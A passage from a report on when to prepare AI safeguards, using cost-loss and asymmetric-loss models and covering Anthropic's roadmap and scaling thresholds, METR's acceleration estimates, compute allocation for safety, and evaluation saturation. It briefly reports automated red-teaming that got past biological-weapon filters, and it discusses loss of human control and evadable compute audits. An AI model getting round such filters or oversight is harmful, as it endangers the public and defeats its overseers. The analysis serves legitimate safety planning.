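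The threshold also depends on what the planner counts in *L* and *C*. *L* includes only the loss the precaution would avert, which can be much less than the total harm. In Thompson's survey of American farms, businesses and other activities, weather caused losses of $12.7 billion a year, but adequate warnings could have averted only $5.3 billion of that. If AI developers ignored half of the outside laboratory's findings, testing would avert $30 million and the threshold would rise to 20%. *C* is lower if the precaution has other uses. If the institute's own team could later reuse $3 million worth of the laboratory's tests, the threshold would fall to 5%.

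### When to be ready

For a safeguard that will be needed eventually, the main decision is when to have it ready. Let *h* be the cost of each month in which the safeguard is ready but the capability has not arrived, and *b* the cost of each month in which the capability exists but the safeguard does not. Delaying the safeguard by a month saves *h* if the capability still hasn't arrived by then and adds *b* if it has. If *F* is the probability that it has arrived, the delay is worthwhile as long as *h* × (1 − *F*) is greater than *b* × *F*. The two sides are equal when *F* = *h*/(*h* + *b*), so the best readiness date is when the probability that the capability has arrived reaches that value.

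This rule came to project planning from inventory management. *Research Notes for Chapter 19* (Baker and Trietsch, 2024) traces it to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951). A shop that orders too much pays for storage, and one that orders too little loses sales. *Bayesian Point Estimation and the PERT Scheduling of Stochastic Activities* (Britney, 1976) applied the same reasoning to project tasks, choosing the time estimates that minimise the cost of being wrong.

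Economists call it asymmetric loss when errors in one direction are worse than errors of the same size in the other. If being late is worse than being early, the best single date to plan around is earlier than the middle of the forecast. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives the general form of this rule, building on work by Clive Granger in 1969.

For example, suppose that *h* is 1 and *b* is 9, so a month without the safeguard is nine times as bad as a month when it sits idle. Suppose also that the arrival date follows a bell curve with a mean of 36 months from now and a standard deviation of 12 months. The planner should be ready when the chance of arrival reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, which happens in month 20.6.

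The expected cost of any readiness date is

(*h* + *b*) × *σ* × *φ*(*z*) + *σ* × *z* × [(*h* + *b*) × *Φ*(*z*) − *h*],

where *σ* is the standard deviation, *z* is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the readiness date (negative if the date is earlier), *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and *Φ* is the area to the left of it. At the best date the second term is zero, which leaves 10 × 12 × 0.1755, or 21.1. The unit is the cost of one idle month.

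| Plan | Ready in month | Chance of being late | Average months idle | Average months exposed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with a correct forecast | 20.6 | 10% | 15.9 | 0.57 | 21.1 |
| Rule with a forecast 12 months too late | 32.6 | 39% | 6.7 | 3.29 | 36.2 |
| Rule with a forecast 12 months too early | 8.6 | 1% | 27.4 | 0.05 | 27.8 |
| Correct forecast, but ready at its mean | 36 | 50% | 4.8 | 4.79 | 47.9 |
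| Ready immediately | 0 | 0.1% | 36.0 | Under 0.01 | 36.0 |

The late-biased forecast adds 15.2 to the cost and the early-biased one adds 6.8, a ratio of a little over two to one. This is much lower than the nine-to-one ratio because the rule already puts the safeguard 15.4 months ahead of the mean, and this margin absorbs much of the error. Small errors add little in either direction. A three-month bias adds about 0.7 if it is late and 0.6 if it is early.

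Planning for the middle of the forecast is worse than either bias. A planner who has a perfect forecast but aims for its mean incurs a cost of 47.9, more than a planner who applies the rule to a forecast that is a year too late. The middle is the right target only when *h* and *b* are equal.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a planner considers being late than being early. A director who accepts a 10% chance of being late is treating a month of exposure as nine times as bad as a month of idleness. The outside laboratory had the same ratio, since a needless hire wasted $6 million and a missed one $54 million. A director who accepts only a 1% chance is treating exposure as 99 times as bad, and should be able to justify that ratio.

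With the nine-to-one ratio, the team should be ready when the chance of arrival reaches 10%, which the institute's corrected forecast puts at about April 2027. The team can't be ready until July 2028, so the director can only start at once and try to shorten the lead time. The chance that the capability has arrived by July 2028 is 33%. In units of the monthly cost of an idle team, getting ready a month sooner avoids 9 × 0.33 of expected exposure and adds 0.67 of expected idleness. The director should therefore pay up to 2.3 times that monthly cost to save the first month.

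### How the answer changes

The margin grows with uncertainty. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 24 months, the best readiness date moves earlier, from month 20.6 to month 5.2, and the expected cost doubles to 42.1, even though the forecast has no bias. Uncertainty about the planner's own project also increases the margin. If the safeguard's completion date has a standard deviation of six months, independent of the arrival date, the combined standard deviation is 13.4 months and the planner should aim for month 18.8.

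These results assume that every month of lateness does the same harm. But each further month of exposure may do more harm than the last, for instance because more people learn how to misuse a model. Christoffersen and Diebold also analyse a loss that rises roughly exponentially on one side. Under that loss, the margin grows with the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation makes the margin four times as long.

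In other cases the whole loss comes at once. A spy needs to steal a model only once, so security that arrives a day after the theft is as useless as security that arrives a year after. If a late safeguard costs a fixed amount *K*, the planner should be ready when the chance that the capability will arrive in the coming month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, reaches *h*/*K*. With *h* at 1 and *K* at 60, that is month 20.8 in the example, almost the same date as before.

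The advice reverses when *h* exceeds *b*. Suppose a government is considering a detailed technical standard for AI systems. If it adopts the standard too early, companies spend money every month complying with requirements that don't fit the systems they end up building. If it adopts the standard too late, existing laws cover most of the gap. With *h* at 9 and *b* at 1, the best date is month 51.4, by which the capability has a 90% chance of having arrived. That is more than a year after the mean. A 12-month early bias now raises the expected cost from 21.1 to 36.2, and a 12-month late bias raises it to 27.8. If *h* and *b* are both 1, either bias raises the cost from 9.6 to 14.0.

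The best date to plan around differs from the middle of the forecast, so it matters who adds the margin. A forecaster worried about lateness may publish an early date as a warning, and a planner who mistakes it for the midpoint will then add a second margin. In the example, this double margin moves the readiness date to month 5.2 and raises the expected cost from 21.1 to 31.0. The early date also misleads anyone for whom acting too early costs more than acting too late, such as the government with its technical standard. Forecasters serve all of these users better by publishing unadjusted probabilities and letting each planner add a margin.

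### What each error costs in practice

When a dangerous capability arrives earlier than forecast, the most direct harm is that a company has a model that can help with a dangerous task and no safeguard to stop customers from using it that way. If the company has promised to hold back such a model, it loses months of revenue instead, and the temptation to break the promise grows each month.

Forecasts that predict capabilities too late can also leave testers unable to measure them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A team that expected slow progress may not have a harder test ready when that happens, so it can't tell a model slightly above the top of the old test from one far above it. Managers may not notice that the harder test is missing, because the team still looks busy.

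Unprepared governments write rules in a hurry. Sarma and colleagues list "regulatory chaos" among the consequences of inadequate preparation, along with safety failures in high-stakes fields. A legislature acting in the weeks after an accident has little time to consult the people who would apply the law.

Forecasts that are too early do more varied harm than forecasts that are too late, and the harm is easier to overlook. The most obvious harm is idle capacity. Specialists hired to find a capability that doesn't exist yet draw salaries, lose practice and eventually leave, so the team may be weakest when the capability arrives. A funder that spends its capital on an expected emergency won't have that money when the real one comes.

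Forecasts that are too early can also draw money away from slow research. If a capability is expected next year, a five-year study looks pointless, and funders choose projects that can finish in time. Sarma and colleagues point out that research programmes take years to mature and that stopping and starting them as forecasts shift is expensive. If forecasters say every year for ten years that the capability is a year away, the field could end up with many quick fixes and none of the work that needed ten years.

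Rules written too early may fit the technology badly. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than start-ups, barriers to sharing models openly that concentrate power in a few laboratories, limits on using AI for defence, and research that nobody attempts because of the rules. Rules written in a hurry can look like rules written too early, so a bad law isn't enough to show which way the forecast was wrong.

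A false alarm also reduces the forecaster's credibility. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith studied how the public's compliance with warnings affects the value of those warnings. The villagers in the fable stopped coming when about 67% of the alarms were false. They should have kept coming if the sheep were worth more than three times the effort of running to save them, and Roulston and Smith suspect the villagers had not compared the two.

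Forecasters have to account for how the public actually reacts to false alarms, however, and the cost-loss model can include this. Let *K* now be the damage that a false alarm does to the response to later warnings. Acting then costs *C* plus (1 − *p*) × *K* on average, and the threshold rises from *C*/*L* to (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K*). If a false alarm costs the institute $10 million in lost support for later work, its threshold for hiring the outside laboratory rises from 10% to 23%, so hiring is still right at a true probability of 30%.

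### The case for planning for early arrival

Sarma and colleagues give premises for and against the claim that being unprepared is worse than preparing too early, and some of these premises are much stronger than others.

Supporters argue that *b* is large because the harm would be severe. If AI transforms the economy and society in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, they say, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and the country may fall behind better-organised rivals. But *b* should include only the harm that preparation would prevent, and a testing institute would do little about national competitiveness.

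They add that these harms are vivid and that people will know whom to blame. Officials have good reason to fear blame, but blame doesn't make the harm any larger. If anything, we should expect that fear to make officials over-prepare for visible disasters.

Their next premise is that early preparation costs little. If the transformation doesn't come until 2050, the country will merely have invested too soon in testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring. This is plausible if the preparation is a year or two early, but the cost grows with each idle month. In the nine-to-one example, being ready 20 years early costs 240, as much as being almost 27 months late. The premise also leaves out regulation, the form of preparation that critics worry about most.

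Supporters reply that the investments are worthwhile whenever the transformation comes, because they strengthen American leadership in AI. If that were entirely true, *h* would be zero or less and the country should be ready immediately. It is only partly true, because people who know how to test AI systems remain useful as the systems change, but a benchmark that saturates within two years will not help in 2050.

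Critics answer that resources spent on speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems or beneficial uses of AI. This is correct, and a careful planner already accounts for it by including in *C* whatever else the money would have achieved.

Their point about premature regulation is stronger, but it applies only to some measures. A testing team imposes no compliance costs on start-ups and doesn't stop anyone from sharing a model. The objection therefore raises *h* for binding rules but barely changes it for the institute.

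Critics also say that people underrate these costs because they are diffuse, delayed and partly unmeasurable, since "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". That is a good reason to look for such costs, but it doesn't show that they are large, and a government that accepted it as proof could not justify any regulation.

The critics' last objection, that a possible catastrophe can justify any amount of spending, fails if the planner counts only the harm that each additional precaution would prevent. Suppose a second outside laboratory also charges $6 million but would prevent only a further $4 million of harm. Its threshold is 6/4, or 150%, so no forecast could justify hiring it. The objection does succeed against a planner who counts the harm of the whole catastrophe when justifying each item in the budget.

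Sarma and colleagues generally recommend actions that are useful across many scenarios, rather than choosing a side. For security and safety policies, however, they accept the asymmetry and advise planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

That judgement seems right for testing, but Sarma and colleagues don't quantify how bad exposure or idleness would be, so the advice doesn't yield a date. In the example, the capability has a 10% chance of having arrived by month 20.6, a 5% chance by month 16.3 and a 1% chance by month 8.1. A planner could call any of these dates plausible. To choose between them, the planner has to decide whether exposure is 9, 19 or 99 times as bad as idleness.

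### Whether early is always the safer error

Preparing earlier always reduces the chance of being caught without a safeguard. If "safer" means only this, the claim that preparing earlier is safer is true but of little use, because it would justify preparing for everything immediately. In the example, being ready at once costs 36.0, which is about 70% more than the best plan and almost the same as relying on a forecast that is a year too late.

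Ronen and Trietsch's *Optimal Scheduling of Purchasing Orders for Large Projects* describes managers who want to order every component as soon as possible because delays bring high penalties, and who may then pay too much to store the parts. The pathogen team faces a similar problem. If security clearances take a year and laboratory equipment takes two months to arrive, equipment ordered on the first day will age for ten months before the team can use it.

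Carter's study of weather decisions used five-hour forecasts of cloud height and visibility for Seattle between September 1965 and March 1966 to calculate what aircraft operators would have lost under different strategies. "Play it safe" meant preparing for conditions one category worse than the forecast, and "gambling" meant preparing for one category better.

| Strategy | Cloud height: expense as share of preventable losses | Visibility: expense as share of preventable losses |
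|---|---|---|
| Minimise average expense, using probabilities | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Follow the forecast category | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| Gamble | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Play it safe | 13.2% | 11.7% |

Playing it safe was the most expensive strategy for both. This follows from the cost estimates, which an aeronautics professor drew up with aircraft operators. On a scale where the worst outcome costs 1, preparing for the worst weather and getting the best cost 0.75, while a correct forecast would have cost nothing. Preparing for the best weather and getting the worst cost 1, but very bad weather is expensive even when operators expect it. A correct forecast would still have cost 0.70, so the error added only 0.30.

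The same could be true of some AI safeguards. If a capability would do most of its damage even with a particular safeguard in place, introducing that safeguard late adds little harm, however terrible the capability is. Advocates of early preparation therefore have to show both that the danger is great and that their measure works.

Thompson assumed that users with little capital would want to avoid a ruinous run of losses, and Carter notes that such users should take precautions more often than they would under the long-run rule. This supports early preparation if precautions are cheap, but expensive precautions can themselves ruin the user. After hiring the outside laboratory for five false alarms, an institute with $30 million in reserve could not afford to hire it again.

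A planner also has to choose what to minimise. *The Critical Ratio Rule*, an appendix to Baker and Trietsch's scheduling textbook, justifies minimising expected cost on the grounds that the decision is repeated over the long run. But a dangerous capability may arrive only once, and a planner who could not survive the worst outcome may reasonably spend more than the expected cost justifies, or use another standard, such as minimising regret.

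For the pathogen team, a forecast that is too early is probably safer than one that is too late. Its staff would still be somewhat useful if the capability arrived later than expected, while a gap in testing could do great harm. For a binding rule that is hard to repeal, the opposite could easily be true. Some measures involve both kinds of decision, and a planner can time them separately. The institute could hire biologists and write tests now, since doing so too early would do little harm, and wait to recommend a legal pass mark until it has seen what the models can do.

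## Setting deadlines, staff and computing power for safety inside AI companies

An AI company has the same timing problem as the institute but more ways to deal with it. It sees its models months before outsiders do, it can move people and computing power between projects, and it can hold a model back until a safeguard is ready. It is also under more pressure to delay safety work, because the same people and chips could be improving its next model.

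### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives no probability for its forecast of automated research by early 2027 and no later dates, so readers can't tell how much risk of being late the company accepts. Anthropic does keep a public log of what happens to each goal.

| Goal | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report on data retention | Finished in March; no follow-up goal |
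| Roadmap for policymakers | Met in July |
| Experimental security projects, first phase | Due 15 May, moved to 30 September, "broadly achieved" |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that outdo human testers | Met before the target of 1 January 2027 |
| Keeping models in line with Claude's Constitution, which sets out how they should behave | Retired in its current form |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Due 1 January 2027 |
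| Close monitoring of its own AI development | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Broad hardening of security | Due 1 July 2027, now with goals for data centres |

Anthropic had set itself a pass-or-fail test for its automated attacks. Between April and September 2026, it offered bounties to people who could get past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then ran an automated attacker on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the bounties.

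The delayed goal covered two security projects, a mock-up of a research environment under extreme security and a way to check that an output came from a particular model. Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months because it had moved "the relevant resources" to the broad hardening, which it thought would do more for safety. It didn't say whether those resources were people, money or computing power. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". The lead-time argument applies here within a company, because a safeguard that can't be ready before the capability is less useful than one that can. By October Anthropic had still built prototypes and studied which systems would take longest to change, but had done little on the matching physical security.

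The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It also tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective. Until it decides, the roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none under alignment, and the earliest date in Anthropic's own forecast is a few months away.

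### From fixed commitments to public goals

None of these dates binds Anthropic, which is a change from its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That policy set required controls for each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to meet them whatever its competitors did. The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing power (the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods) so that a model wouldn't cross a threshold between rounds of tests.

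Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. A company can't set such a buffer without forecasting how fast ability grows with computing power. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

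The largest change came in February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic mainly cited a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also said it could not yet specify which tests or safeguards future models would need, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. The roadmap's goals are meant to be ambitious, and Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly.

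SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates company safety policies, had earlier called the October 2024 version a step backwards because it replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions that outsiders would find harder to check. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supports this objection. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately back up its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions.

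The collective action argument is a reasonable defence of not promising to stop alone. It is a weaker defence of leaving the dates non-binding, since these goals cover work that Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. But a binding date might have led Anthropic to choose easier goals, or to finish the experimental projects on time by doing less of the hardening it considered more useful.

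### A threshold that a forecast can meet

Anthropic still sets capability thresholds, and a forecast can be enough to meet one of them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, AI crosses the threshold for automated research if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI also crosses it if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities advancing at double the previous rate, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

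The previous rate is the fastest Anthropic has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic may look when it "expects" a doubling, or how confident it must be. Someone could claim the threshold has been met whether they expect the rate to double next month or in 2029.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power normally triples each year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. To double that rate, the company would have to achieve 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year.

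This takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of ordinary improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Suppose also that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that speed takes nine times the labour. Doubling the labour would raise annual growth only from 9-fold to about 14-fold.

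Many estimates of AI's effect measure researchers' output rather than the overall rate of progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated from the amount of code Anthropic produces that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' effective output. In the policy's example, an increase of that size could still leave the rate of progress well short of double.

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors fully offset the speedup. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

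### METR's measurement

The main outside evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

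The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and its benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

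METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

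The result surprised some well-informed forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company therefore has better evidence about its own pace than outsiders do, and forecasters who see only released models will tend to notice an acceleration late.

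Faster progress also means that models improve more during any delay in safety work. Anthropic postponed its security projects by four and a half months. At 1.9 times the old rate, models improved as much in that time as they used to in eight and a half months. If a safeguard takes as long to build as before, work on it has to start when models are less capable for it to be ready for a given level of capability.

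### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

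METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

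There are three arguments that it has not. First, the estimate of 1.9 is below two. Second, METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, which could be higher than that average. Third, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone raised the rate to only about 1.7 times the earlier average.

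The third argument is weak, because Anthropic does not require AI to have caused the whole doubling. The baseline could also be wrong in the other direction, since AI was already helping with research by 2025. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold is a close call based on the progress it has observed, but the case that it has is stronger based on the progress it expects. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and nothing obvious will stop it from accelerating, a company would need a specific reason not to expect it to reach twice the old rate.

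Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to obtain an external review of any heavily redacted risk report on the models concerned, but it would not stop development. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Declaring the threshold met a few months too early would therefore lead to little more than a review and some awkward publicity. Anthropic should declare the threshold met in a close case, by the same reasoning that favours early preparation when *h* is small.

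### Margins and early warnings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also uses forecasts in its safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability. It requires them during development for models that have "Critical" capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it.

One sign of Critical capability in AI research is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, and anyone who waited to observe it would be late, because three months at five times the old speed would already have produced 15 months of ordinary progress. OpenAI therefore also uses the arrival of a superhuman AI research scientist as a leading indicator.

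Google DeepMind's safety tests take into account how soon a model might reach a dangerous level of capability. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets critical capability levels and lower alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

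This approach requires less forecasting than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the company only has to predict as far ahead as its next tests. That gives enough warning for a safeguard that takes a few months to develop, but not for secure buildings or new chips, which need a forecast years ahead.

### Staff and OpenAI's 20% pledge

None of the three frameworks specifies how many staff or what share of spending should go to safety, and few companies publish either figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave one of the few public counts when he told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Anthropic's roadmap shows that the company moved resources from one security goal to another, but not how many people work on either.

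In July 2023, OpenAI said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade, and gave a new team four years to solve the problem of controlling it. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

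Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only 20% of what the company had in mid-2023. If that total doubled every year (an invented rate), the same amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. OpenAI also published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether the team was getting its share.

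### Gan's model of dividing computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how much computing power a company should give to safety research, when, and which other uses should get less. In the model, one company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers the period from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months.

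In Gan's model, a company moving at full speed puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Gan assumes that the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is then 75%. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

The chance of catastrophe in any month, given that none has happened yet, is

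[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*).

*F* is the level of capability, *v* is how fast it is rising, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. *h* is now the danger of each month spent at that level of capability, rather than the cost of an idle month, and *k* is the danger of each step up. Adding the monthly chances of catastrophe over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

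Early safety work protects more because *S* reduces all the danger that follows. Suppose a discovery halves the hazard from then on. If the company makes it at the start, *H* falls by half and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 50%. If the company makes it when capability is halfway to its endpoint, a quarter of the hazard has already passed, and the probability drops only to 58%. Customers also lose less for each percentage point of computing power they give up early, because there is less computing power then and the models are weaker.

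Gan compares several ways for customers to fund extra safety research. In each, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

| Safety research's share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in stages to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

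About 17 points of the 24-point fall come from spending more on safety, and the other 7 come from spending it early. If the starting probability is 25%, the last plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by about half. The size of this reduction depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan sets this productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75% to 40%.

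The model also leaves out hiring. A company that wants to devote a third of its computing power to safety from the first month needs researchers who know how to use it, and it has to recruit them before the period begins. AI systems able to take over coding could do some of the safety research, but the company would then be trusting the systems it was trying to make safe. A forecast that puts the automated coder's arrival too late therefore does more harm under front-loading, because the company would miss the months when safety work is most valuable.

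Taking computing power for safety from capability research instead of customers delays each new capability. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models and makes customers wait longer for better ones. In the baseline, customers are the better source if they can use more than 63.5% of computing power once capability research ends. This threshold stays between about 60% and 64% for periods of 9 to 36 months, so a company could make this choice without a precise forecast of how fast AI will advance.

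The current split of computing power matters more. Once capability research takes more than 64% of the total, a company loses less by taking computing power for safety from capability research than from customers, however much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that computing power for extra safety research should come out of capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

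Gan also tests what happens if the company must fix its shares before it knows how safety research works. The 13 cases differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models and whether it also advances capability. In the ten cases where safety research does not advance capability, the best fixed rule comes within 0.28 percentage points of the constant shares the company would have chosen had it known. In the other three, the fixed rule can do about six points worse at the 11.5% budget, because the company could have done more safety work than it committed to.

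This lends some support to a promise like OpenAI's, as long as the company promises a share of its current computing power and not of what it had at an earlier date. However, the penalty is small only compared with other constant shares. A constant share still loses the seven points gained by spending early, so a company would do better to promise shares that change when its models reach agreed milestones.

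Outsiders could enforce such a promise only if they could see how the company uses its chips. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week of 2026. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and publish the totals. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error that large could hide an entire 5% safety share. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

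## Budgeting for evaluations as capabilities grow

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied on benchmarks that were close to saturation, the point at which models score so high on a test that it no longer measures progress. Any test of a growing ability eventually saturates. A testing body should therefore start work on a new test suite (a set of tasks scored together) before the old one saturates. How soon that happens depends on how fast AI improves, so every evaluation budget relies on a forecast of AI progress, whether or not the forecast is stated.

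### How long a test suite lasts

A hypothetical institute measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. The institute's evaluation suite can measure time horizons up to 16 times as long as that of today's best model. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, they will reach the suite's limit after four doublings, or 16 months. A replacement takes nine months to build, so work on it has to start within seven months.

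In general, a suite that reaches *R* times the present level lasts *d* × log₂(*R*) months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. Subtracting the build time gives the latest safe start. If the institute starts in month 7 and is wrong about the doubling time, this is what happens:

| Doubling time | Old suite lasts until | New suite ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months without a usable test |
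| 4 months | Month 16 | Month 16 | No gap |
| 6 months | Month 24 | Month 16 | Ready 8 months early |

Suppose the institute gives these doubling times chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, and thinks a month without a usable test is nine times as bad as a month in which a finished suite sits idle. Starting in month 7 then has an expected loss equivalent to 11 idle months, 9 of which come from the risk of having no usable test. Starting in month 3 reduces the expected loss to 5 idle months, because the new suite is ready by month 12, in time for even the fastest case. The institute should therefore start four months earlier than its central forecast suggests.

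Doubling a suite's range, to 32 times today's level, makes it last only four months longer. Cutting the build time from nine months to five would gain the same amount of time.

The new suite also needs tasks far harder than current models can manage. Its designers begin in month 7, finish in month 16 and want the suite to last until month 32. In the 25 months from month 7 to month 32, the length of the tasks that models can manage doubles 6.25 times, so the suite's longest tasks must be about 76 times as long as those that models can manage when the work begins. The designers can't check that such tasks distinguish strong models from stronger ones, because no model capable enough for that test exists yet.

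The pathogen team is in a worse position because it needs 18 months to prepare its tests. With a four-month doubling time, models would improve about 23-fold in that time. A suite that covered capabilities only up to 16 times the January 2027 level would be obsolete before the team could use it. Biology also lacks an agreed unit like the time horizon, so the director would have to infer the doubling time from test scores, which track progress poorly near the top and bottom of their scale.

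If one team takes nine months to build a suite that covers four doublings, it will fall behind once the doubling time drops below 2.25 months. If the pace in the example doubled, cutting the doubling time from four months to two, each suite would last only eight months, a month less than it takes to build. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but its comparison uses a different measure of capability, and the four-month doubling time may already include some of that acceleration.

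### How METR's suite ran out

In January 2026, METR enlarged its evaluation suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On the new suite, the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the choice of tasks alone can change the measured pace by about a fifth.

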